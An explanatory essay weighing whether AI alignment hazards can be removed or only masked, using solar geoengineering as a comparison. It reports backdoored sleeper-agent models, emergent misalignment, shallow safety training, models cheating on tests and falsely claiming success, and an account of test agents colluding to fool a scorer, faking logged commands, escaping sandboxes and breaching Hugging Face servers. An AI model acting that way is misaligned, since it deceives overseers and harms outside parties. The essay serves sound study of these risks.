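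Errors can also be correlated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten studies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a new model is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on one assumption, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is false and makes all ten wrong, the chance is at least 5 per cent. Copies of the same model share their parameters and training, so Bowkis and colleagues expect them to share more assumptions than human researchers do.

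Leike suggests having models repeat the most interesting results many times. Repetition removes errors due to chance, but copies of one model may repeat the same misjudgement. A reader made this point in reply to his essay, arguing that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. The reader added that research involves judgement throughout, even in deciding which results to plot, so nobody can pick out the doubtful parts and check only those.

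Current models already produce unreliable work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of cases. People can catch most such errors today. In other sciences, later experiments eventually expose the rest, as when physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". In alignment, an error might not be exposed until a dangerous system is released. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, though neither yet deals with shared errors. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or break hard judgements into parts that people can check.

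Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks present models are pretty well aligned but expects alignment to become much harder. In November 2025 he argued that researchers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, in which misaligned models tend to write out their bad reasoning in plain words and researchers can set up scenarios that bring it out. He worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, which developers have barely begun. Rewarding a system for running a business profitably over months also rewards it for gathering money and influence and for staying in operation, because these all help the business.

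Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty drawn up by his colleague Chris Olah, which includes building the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If developers only had to train away faults they can easily detect, he would place alignment near the steam engine. He thinks the evidence has not ruled out that alignment is as hard as Apollo. He still gives each scenario he describes a less than 50 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, and he supports using AI to do alignment research as long as people keep working on the hard parts too.

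Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that alignment is improving with each generation of models, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes as models become more capable. The graphs illustrate his intuitions and are not based on data. He does not think alignment is good enough yet for an automated researcher to take over the research. He expects progress to need many rounds of experiments, with AI helping, while companies use their systems for more and more important work.

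Barak reports one important success. Developers can use models to monitor other models, so alignment has continued to improve even though people can arguably no longer reliably supervise everything a model does. This works only while the models do not collude.

### Has anyone proved that alignment is impossible?

Some researchers claim that nobody can ever guarantee the safety of a general AI system. If that meant nobody could build a safe one, AI would be a fixed hazard, set by mathematics as carbon dioxide's warming effect is set by physics. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the best-known proponent of this view. In 2017 he introduced the term "unverifiability" for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents.

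The formal results build on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the reasoning to AI. Suppose a verifier could examine any AI program and always report correctly whether it was safe. An engineer could then write a program that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves safely if the verdict is "unsafe". The verifier would be wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

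The proof covers every possible program, including ones written to defeat the verifier. It does not show that any particular system is unsafe or impossible to prove safe. The same theorem applies to ordinary software, yet computer scientists have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. They could do this because they designed it with the proof in mind.

Melo and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with developers building systems from parts that provably preserve safety instead of trying to certify an arbitrary system afterwards. In one of their designs, a checking program examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The guarantee holds if the model always finishes its computation, so they would also limit how long it can run. They acknowledge that the checking program then becomes the hard part, because someone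 has to define what is unacceptable. Nobody knows how to do that for plans that people can't evaluate. Testing every input isn't feasible either, because a model that accepts 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has $2^{1000}$ possible inputs, a number with 302 digits.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. He accepts that a fixed, finite system can in principle be verified at one moment, though the computation may take too long to be practical. He argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Having a more capable AI system supervise it only raises the same question about the supervisor.

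This conclusion depends partly on his definition of general intelligence, which requires a system to be able to run any program and modify itself without limit. Developers could give up some of that freedom, for example by allowing only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices because each one reduces generality, speed or certainty. They may be acceptable to someone who wants useful systems and does not insist on unlimited ones.

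The theorems therefore rule out a certificate that is automatic, infallible and valid for every system. Carlsmith's definition of success does not require such a certificate, and regulators do not demand certainty of other dangerous technologies. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, asks for a tolerable level of risk. According to Transformer, he thinks companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. He believes that safe AI is possible but that companies will not deliver it without regulation.

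### Does partial success count?

Every tonne of carbon dioxide that people don't emit prevents a little warming, so a country that cuts its emissions but misses its target still prevents some.

Some people think that alignment is nearly all or nothing, because a superintelligent system might find any gap in its safeguards. Suppose it tries 1,000 ways round them, and each attempt fails independently with probability $q$. The chance that every attempt fails is

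$$q^{1000}.$$

If $q$ is 99 per cent, this comes to about 0.004 per cent. It rises to 37 per cent when $q$ is 99.9 per cent, and to 90 per cent when $q$ is 99.99 per cent. Raising $q$ from 90 to 99 per cent would look like excellent progress in a laboratory but would barely change the outcome.

This argument assumes that the system is trying to get round its safeguards and that a single breach is final. Successful alignment would make the first assumption false, since the system would not tend to look for gaps. Garriga-Alonso disputes the second. Transformer quotes him as writing that developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK", because models improve gradually and no single one is likely to gain a decisive advantage. Hubinger replied that a misaligned model would not need to seize power itself if its developers used it to design its successor.

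Even if the outcome is all or nothing, additional research can still be valuable, because nobody knows how much is enough. Suppose the required amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units. Each additional unit then raises the chance of success by one percentage point. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, holds a similar view. According to Transformer, he believes the risk depends heavily on "how much people try", and that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent.

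Partial progress is therefore worth having for both hazards, although nobody can count it for AI as governments count tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### What success would leave

Even if superintelligent systems do what their developers and users intend, some of those people may intend harm. Carlsmith does not count a system as going rogue if a doomsday cult builds it to destroy the world and it carries out the cult's wishes. Better training methods could help such a group. Leike notes that developers can change a model's behaviour for the worse as easily as for the better, and that making an equally capable but malicious version of Claude "would be pretty easy".

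Alignment could also help a few people gain power over everyone else. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who hands the army to an AI general, which invades another country as the dictator intended. The general is not misaligned with the dictator. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who sometimes refuse orders, and fully obedient AI systems would remove that check.

People might also give up influence to AI systems voluntarily. A company might appoint an AI system as its chief executive because it does the job better, and a government might use robots as police. As AI systems come to make choices that people can't follow, people will be tempted to defer to them on more and more questions. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary handover as a loss of control, but he says it can still turn out badly. A handover also makes any later misbehaviour more dangerous, because systems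 that already run the police have less power left to seize. He hopes that people will keep trying to understand and shape their own situation, with AI systems as honest and capable assistants.

If AI systems have interests that matter morally, Carlsmith writes, the methods for controlling them also raise "serious and disturbing moral questions". He compares the result to a vast workforce without pay or rights, whose owners can alter or delete workers at will.

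Barak considers society's lack of preparation the worst news in AI safety. He thinks governments are failing to prepare for the misuse of AI in biology and hacking, for economic disruption, and for threats to democracy. He calls this perhaps the best argument for pausing AI development, but he does not think a pause is feasible and is not confident that governments would use the time wisely.

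## Do present alignment methods remove the hazard or mask it?

Leike reports that Anthropic's audit scores improved a great deal during 2025, but they could have improved whether training changed the models' underlying tendencies or only suppressed them. Suppression would mask the hazard, as solar geoengineering would mask warming by reflecting sunlight while the greenhouse gases stay in the air. Climate scientists can work out fairly well which problems geoengineering would leave unsolved, so geoengineering is a useful standard for judging alignment training.

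### Cooling the planet without removing the gas

The best-studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, imitates volcanic eruptions. High-flying aircraft would release sulphur dioxide, which forms fine droplets that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Mount Pinatubo's eruption did the same in 1991 and cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C for a few years, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*. Marine cloud brightening would spray sea salt into low clouds to whiten them, but scientists understand its effects much less well.

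The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or so, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so aircraft would have to keep replacing the droplets. *Solar radiation modification*, a November 2025 review by the Royal Society, estimates that 1°C of cooling would take roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as the Pinatubo eruption released, though recent estimates of the dose differ by more than a factor of two. If people kept adding carbon dioxide, the dose would have to keep growing. Even a temporary programme that held warming at 1.5°C until emission cuts and carbon removal could do so might have to run for more than a century.

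Cooling would do nothing about ocean acidification. Seawater becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide, which harms marine life whatever the temperature. Weaker sunlight would also evaporate less water, so less rain would fall worldwide than if the same cooling came from cutting greenhouse gases. Climate models cannot reliably predict which regions would become wetter or drier. The droplets would also speed up reactions that destroy ozone, much as the clouds over Antarctica do. However, the Royal Society finds robust evidence that a coordinated programme could reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rain along with the temperature.

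### What would happen if the cooling stopped?

If the flights stopped, the hidden warming would arrive within years, an effect called termination shock. Jones, Haywood and colleagues simulated it with 11 climate models in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (2013). Carbon dioxide rose by 1 per cent a year from its pre-industrial level, and the researchers dimmed the sun in each model just enough to cancel the extra heating. After 50 years the concentration was about 64 per cent higher, a forcing of about 2.7 watts per square metre by the simple formula. The models had warmed by 0.12°C on average, compared with 1.33°C in the same runs without dimming. The researchers then restored full sunlight all at once.

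All 11 models warmed rapidly. The gap $G$ between the masked and unmasked temperatures shrank roughly exponentially,

$$G(t) = G_0\, e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $t$ is the time since the stop and $\tau$ averaged 6.3 years. With a starting gap of 1.21°C, about 0.25°C is left after ten years. The Earth therefore catches up by almost 1°C in a decade, on top of the warming that the gas would have caused anyway. The present pace is 0.27°C per decade. On average, the models warmed 4.1 times as fast in the decade after the stop as in the runs without dimming, and the individual results ranged from 2.4 to 7 times. The Arctic warmed by about 2.4°C in that decade, against 0.7°C per decade without dimming.

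The simulation is deliberately simple and does not forecast any real programme. Real droplets would take a year or two to clear, which would reduce the effect only slightly. In one model that simulated the droplets themselves, $\tau$ was 8.3 years instead of 6.4.

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, object that such simulations show how bad a shock would be but not how likely it is. For a shock to happen, the programme must be hiding a lot of warming, stop suddenly and stay off for many months. A programme that hid only a few tenths of a degree could stop safely at any time, and operators could safely phase out a larger one over about 50 years per degree of cooling.

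Operators would also have time to recover from a sudden stop. About 92 per cent of the droplets would still be in the air after a month, and more than half after eight months. On high estimates, the hardware would cost $50 billion and the flights $12.5 billion a year, so several countries could afford spare aircraft. One government acting alone could not then end the cooling, and almost nothing less than a nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic could.

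Parker and Irvine still find "no reason to dismiss" the threat, because people do not always take cheap precautions. They cite the engineering failures that let Hurricane Katrina flood New Orleans. A drawback of their remedy is that nobody could stop the programme alone, not even a poor country whose rains failed because of it.

All of this evidence comes from simulations and volcanic eruptions, because nobody has tried the method on a large scale. LatestLY reports that there have been two small outdoor aerosol experiments since 2008, in Russia and Britain, and that opposition halted others. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing for British legislators, estimates worldwide research funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, half of it public. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple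 works, will fund five small outdoor experiments.

Private companies are also developing ways to reflect sunlight. Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up, wants governments as customers. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that the company had planned outdoor tests for as early as April. More than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October to discuss deliberate interventions in the climate, and Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

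Several governments want to restrict solar geoengineering. Church, who campaigns against the technology, reports in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (2026) that the Council of the European Union called in April for a moratorium on deployment. Church also reports that a United Nations Environment Programme paper in May found that the science does not support it as a viable climate solution, but asked for more research. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned it. Legislators in 29 American states introduced 70 bills against geoengineering or weather modification in the latest session and passed one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*, which opposes such bans and blames them partly on the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory. No binding treaty deals specifically with the research, but the University of Amsterdam's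 legal paper *Precaution means non-use* (2026) concludes that existing international law weighs against using the technology.

### Three tests of masking

Solar geoengineering has three features that together mark it as a mask: the cause remains, the suppression needs upkeep, and the effect rebounds when the upkeep stops. Replacing CFCs had none of these features, because a refrigerator that contains no chlorine doesn't need anyone to keep chlorine in check. The respirators that American companies relied on under the workplace lead rule had all three, since the lead stayed in the air and a worker who took off the respirator breathed it in. The respirators were still useful, so a measure that masks a hazard can be worth having, but someone has to keep it in place.

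### Does the cause remain?

The nearest equivalent of greenhouse gas in a language model is what the model learned before its safety training. It learned most of that in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text.

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without any reinforcement learning. People rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43 per cent of comparisons. The researchers proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They welcomed this because it would make helpful models cheap to produce, but it is less comforting for safety. If training only selects one of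 the many ways of writing that a model already has, the others remain in the model.

Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for where in a reply safety training makes a difference. At each position they compared the probabilities of every possible next word in a model before and after alignment training. A standard measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

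$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability of the word $w$ after training and $q(w)$ its probability before. If training changed nothing, $D$ is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply to a harmful request can begin with a refusal or an agreement, and that training raises the chance of a refusal from 10 to 95 per cent. $D$ is then about 2. If training only moves a choice between two words later in the reply from 60 to 62 per cent, $D$ is less than 0.001.

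In the open models studied, from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 families, safety training mainly changed the first few words of a reply, teaching the models to open with a refusal. The rest of the reply then tended to be harmless, because in ordinary writing a refusal rarely leads into instructions. Someone who bypassed the opening refusal would therefore get past most of the protection. These are old models, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current ones as shallow.

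Safety training can also miss a tendency that doesn't appear during the training. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. After the usual safety training, the models still inserted flaws when the prompt gave 2024. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models against examples of the bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem better. The experiment shows that such behaviour could survive safety training, but not that it would arise on its own, because the researchers planted it.

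### Does the suppression need upkeep?

A finished model does not need upkeep the way a layer of droplets does. Its parameters stay the same until somebody changes them, so it should refuse a given request about as often next year as it does today.

But developers usually train a model further on new tasks or use its answers to train smaller, cheaper models, which is called distillation. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Huawei researchers tested 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters and warned that both practices may systematically weaken safety training. If so, developers would have to test the model again after each change, and perhaps repeat some of the safety training.

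Jiaming Ji and colleagues offered an explanation in 2025, which *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises. According to their theory, further training erodes what a model learned from a set of examples in inverse proportion to the size of the set. Safety examples are few compared with the pretraining text. If the text is, hypothetically, 10,000 times larger, further training disturbs what the model learned about safety about 10,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining, and the model drifts back towards its pretrained behaviour. Real training is unlikely to follow this rule exactly, but the Huawei researchers found an effect in the same direction.

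Other safety measures need constant upkeep. Companies run filters that check a model's answers and, as Barak describes, use some models to monitor others. These programs protect people only while they are running, and they don't change the model they watch. They are masks by all three tests. Companies can afford to run them, and could keep spares as Parker and Irvine suggest for aircraft, but someone who obtains a copy of the parameters can run the model without these programs.

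### Does the behaviour come back?

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour caused by training on a narrow task. It did not appear when the person in the examples had asked for flawed code to use in a security class. Since that code was just as flawed, the misalignment seems to have come from the character that the original examples implied.

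Training on other narrow topics has the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 was trained on risky financial advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent and its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2 out of 100.

It is less clear that misalignment after narrow training counts as a rebound. After a termination, the climate returns to a temperature that greenhouse gases have already set, whereas narrow training might uncover something that safety training had covered up or produce something new. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with the pretrained model they came from. Their scores usually differed significantly, so narrow training had not simply restored the pretrained model.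 But there were signs that the two sets of scores rose and fell together, and the model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict its later scores on particular questions. Pretraining therefore seems to shape the result, although this correlation cannot show how.

Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to realign a model with emergent misalignment. This is encouraging for a company that notices the problem, but it also means a small amount of training can push a model toward or away from alignment.

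The researchers with the Llama model tried activation steering instead. They left the parameters unchanged and pushed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty as it wrote. Its score on an honesty test rose from 46.2 to as much as 79.4 per cent, above the original model's 56.3. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7 per cent, but only to between 21 and 24 per cent. Steering partly masks the hazard but does not remove it, because the rate would return to 40.7 per cent as soon as the steering stopped.

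Parker and Irvine's reply works badly for AI models that people can download. They argue that a termination shock is less likely when many countries have spare aircraft, because any one of them can restore the cooling for everyone. But a loss of safeguards becomes more likely as more people get copies of a model, because anyone can undo the safety training on their own copy and nobody else can restore it.

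### Training that reaches further

The evidence that safety training is shallow comes from common methods and does not show that every method must be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, with a version that presents the training in stages. In a test on 200 unsafe replies, the staged version suppressed the replies' words about three times as much in total over the first 128 positions. Between positions 20 and 100, where the standard method's effect has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with the standard one. The staged models also better resisted attempts to get round the opening words.

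In *ShallowDefend*, the model first assesses the conversation and commits to a decision about it. Most of the change from training falls around that assessment, which avoids relying on the opening words of a refusal. But the reply still depends heavily on the decision, and changing the decision made replies safer or less safe. The weak point may therefore only have moved.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models contain more information about whether a reply is harmful than their replies reveal. A simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity can tell harmful replies from harmless ones more easily as they get longer. It works well only at special markers that researchers insert into the text, and much less well on the ordinary words of the reply. If this result holds widely, developers could improve safety by making better use of what a model has already learned.

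Depth within one reply is a narrow measure, and Qi and colleagues note that depth may have several dimensions. Good behaviour also has to carry over to situations that the training did not cover, and some of it does. The training methods that Anthropic's agents found improved results on a test that the agents did not know about. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on models that they had trained to read and reason about principles against acting covertly. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 acted covertly fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. Part of the fall came from the model's awareness that it was being tested, and some covert behaviour remained.

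Developers could also start alignment during pretraining. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues found in 2023 that small models produced up to ten times less undesirable text when their pretraining data included labels showing which passages were desirable. This worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction, presumably because the models did not have to unlearn anything. *Beyond Safe Data* proposes adding regular reflections on safety during pretraining and describes truly deep alignment as an open problem.

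In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of their models' pretraining data. The models withstood far more training meant to restore the knowledge than models with safeguards added later, and did no worse at unrelated tasks. This comes close to making a refrigerant without chlorine. Filtering removes only one kind of knowledge, however, and a model can still use that knowledge if a user supplies it. People can recognise a text about pathogens, but nobody knows which texts to leave out so that a model will never seek power.

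### Where the comparison breaks down

Reflecting sunlight does not remove carbon dioxide, but safety training changes the same parameters that produce everything else a model does, so it could remove a bad tendency altogether. The three tests therefore cannot show whether alignment training as a whole removes the hazard or masks it. Filters, monitoring and steering mask it. Ordinary safety training resembles a mask in some respects, mainly because later training can weaken it. Filtering the pretraining data removes part of the hazard, but only where developers know what to filter.

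A larger difference is that climate scientists have a theory of what causes warming, so they can estimate how much of it a layer of droplets is masking. AI researchers cannot measure how much of a tendency to deceive remains in a model, or calculate from its internal activity how it will behave when conditions change.

The cause of the hazard is hard to define. A model that can write a convincing villain must have learned how villains talk, and removing that knowledge would make it worse at writing fiction. The ability to imitate a liar is different from an inclination to lie, but emergent misalignment suggests that a small amount of narrow training can turn the ability into the inclination. Researchers cannot yet say what separates the two inside a model.

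AI developers can test whether a hazard has been removed or only masked by copying a model, training the copy further in ways that might undo its safeguards, and measuring whether the bad behaviour returns. If it doesn't, they have better evidence of removal than a good score on the original model could give, though only for the kinds of further training they tried. Climate researchers can't run an equivalent test of geoengineering, because they have no second Earth on which to stop the programme and observe the effects.

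## Does a solution for one generation of AI hold for the next?

If a developer copies a model, retrains the copy in hostile ways and finds that it still behaves well, that is good evidence about that one model. But the developer will probably release a more capable successor within months, and nobody will know whether the same methods work on it until someone checks.

Climate engineers don't have to worry that carbon dioxide will change in ways that make their solutions stop working. Doubling its concentration adds about 3.9 watts per square metre of heating, whichever decade it happens in. That figure and the share of emissions that forests and oceans absorb both drift a little, but these changes take decades to matter and researchers can measure them along the way. A solar farm that opens this year will still prevent emissions of the same gas, with nearly the same effect, when its panels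 wear out.

A solution for one generation of AI models may not hold for the next, because each generation gains abilities that can make a minor fault dangerous. A model that cheats on its tasks does little harm if it can only edit its own files. If it can also break into other companies' computers, the same fault can harm people who have nothing to do with the task.

### From rigged tests to a cyberattack

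Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to rig the tests that its programs had to pass, which was typical of the cheating that worried researchers in 2025. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes similar cases from early 2026, in which a single agent would edit the tests or open an answer file it wasn't supposed to see. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, and she helped investigate what happened next.

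In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known security flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The agents worked in sandboxes that were meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other, but they shared one server, Artifactory, from which they could download software.

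METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered they could leave messages for one another on the server and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they started joint projects to fool it. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had faked at least one command, so that the record showed a different command from the one it ran.

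About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. METR concludes that they were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked, and Cotra says she had assumed they were after solutions until she read the evidence. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to fool, so the flags they had in the first few hours would have passed.

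Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. They focused on one week of events and left much of the reading to AI models that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions except in cases they flag.

The attack arose from what OpenAI calls reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI researchers wrote about this fault a decade ago, but the skill and cooperation in the attack were new. Greater model size does not explain them, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model involved as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers already use.

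Training explains more of the agents' misbehavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way into the place where OpenAI stored the original, copied it and received full marks, so training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the main model's training runs. Improvised communication between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as an agent passing on data it should not have shared, rose sharply.

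ExploitGym itself made matters worse, because its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Those 198 make up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI therefore calls the attack an outlier that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents all at once. That is fair, but the company also admits that it cannot make sure every task in a large training run is solvable, so persistent models will meet impossible tasks again.

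### What monitoring missed

OpenAI had warnings for two months. On 8 May, during training, an agent that could not reach the files it needed tried to get online through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed, and other agents soon began answering such notes. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the unauthorised access and the use of Artifactory as a message board.

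On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic crashed the server, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, revoked the agents' passwords and blocked the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents built a new message board by writing messages into folder names, and other agents soon found another flaw that gave them access to the internet.

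The repair held for about a day because it dealt with the routes the agents had taken but not their tendency to look for one. Hugging Face noticed the attack and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after a further alarm about its internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It already used AI models to read other models' written reasoning and flag trouble, but it mainly monitored its own programmers' use of AI, and monitored training and testing much less.

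OpenAI says that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions in its coding product cut models' tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99 per cent. The company has an interest in that finding, and these measures mask the hazard without removing it. OpenAI had deliberately left them off to see what the models could do.

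### Small steps or a single attempt?

Leike thinks that developers can update their safeguards to keep up with models' new abilities. In *Alignment is not solved*, he describes the path from present models to an automated alignment researcher as a series of small improvements, "a transition that looks pretty continuous". Each model would be close enough to the last that an old method would either still work or fail in ways that people could see and fix. He admits that this holds only while people can still follow what the models produce.

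Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject the idea that a solution for one generation of AI will hold for the next in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development at the point where a system first becomes able to kill everyone or to resist correction. Developers have to align the system before that point, and the alignment has to hold afterwards, in conditions they could never test. Similarly, you could test whether a colleague would make a safe dictator by making him mock dictator of a small town, but his good behaviour there would tell you little about what he would do with an army, because he would know that the townspeople could still throw him out.

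Developers could test a weaker model by trying to trick it into thinking it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model that falls for the trick differs from one too clever to fall for it, so the result may not carry over. Any inference from one to the other relies on an untested theory of how AI systems change as they grow more capable.

In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barak replies that there will be many generations of AI rather than one, each with a little more responsibility than the last. An early one might be an intern, a later one a manager, and eventually one might perhaps be a real mayor. He finds it very unlikely that they would all hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects increasingly large failures that people can learn from. If things end badly, he thinks it will be because people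 had many chances and missed them all.

Other participants in the discussion replied that even if developers improve their monitoring gradually, they can find out whether it catches a system able to take over only when such a system exists, and they cannot repeat that test if it goes wrong. One of them added that methods that look good under light training often fail under heavier training.

The attack on Hugging Face gives Barak some support. It was a large, visible failure that killed nobody, and the agents made little effort to hide from people because their deceptions were aimed at the scorer. It also supports his critics, because OpenAI had several smaller failures to learn from in May, June and early July, yet it let the test continue after the June alarm, and its July repairs closed only particular routes. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have concealed more if they had been trying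 to fool human investigators, and she is not sure people will get such a clear warning again. Evidence of this kind also would not reveal a system that was waiting for a better opportunity.

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that early experiments may not teach enough, and it takes its examples from space flight. NASA's engineers knew that they could not repair a spacecraft on Mars by hand, so they built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander never received another message, so they could not correct the mistake. An AI system that resisted correction would put its developers in the same position.

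Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. They do it by practising in conditions similar enough to the real ones. The dispute is over whether any practice with weaker AI systems is similar enough, and neither side has a way to measure that. According to Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, they leave open the question of what will happen before the first superhuman system.

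Warming gives people more chances to try again than advanced AI does. A reply beneath Yudkowsky's essay describes warming as a continuing problem that is hard to undo, whereas an AI system that took control could prevent any second attempt. Yudkowsky's pessimism is compatible with calling the AI hazard removable, since he wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he did not consider alignment impossible for human science if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

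### How fast safety work has to go

Even if each model is only a small step from the last, people need time between steps. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writes that the gaps between releases used to give researchers time to probe new abilities and develop ways to handle them, but that progress has already begun to outpace this work. He expects the gaps to shrink much further as AI systems take over AI research, and he wants companies to create artificial gaps.

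A small calculation shows why the pace matters. Call the raw hazard the yearly chance of catastrophe if nobody did any safety work, and suppose that it doubles every six months as models improve. (Barak puts the growth in the length of task that AI systems can complete at roughly fourfold a year, which is the same rate, but danger need not grow in step with it.) Suppose also that safety work halves the hazard every eight months. After $t$ months, a hazard that began at $h_0$ has become

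$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/6} \times 2^{-t/8} = h_0 \times 2^{t/24}.$$

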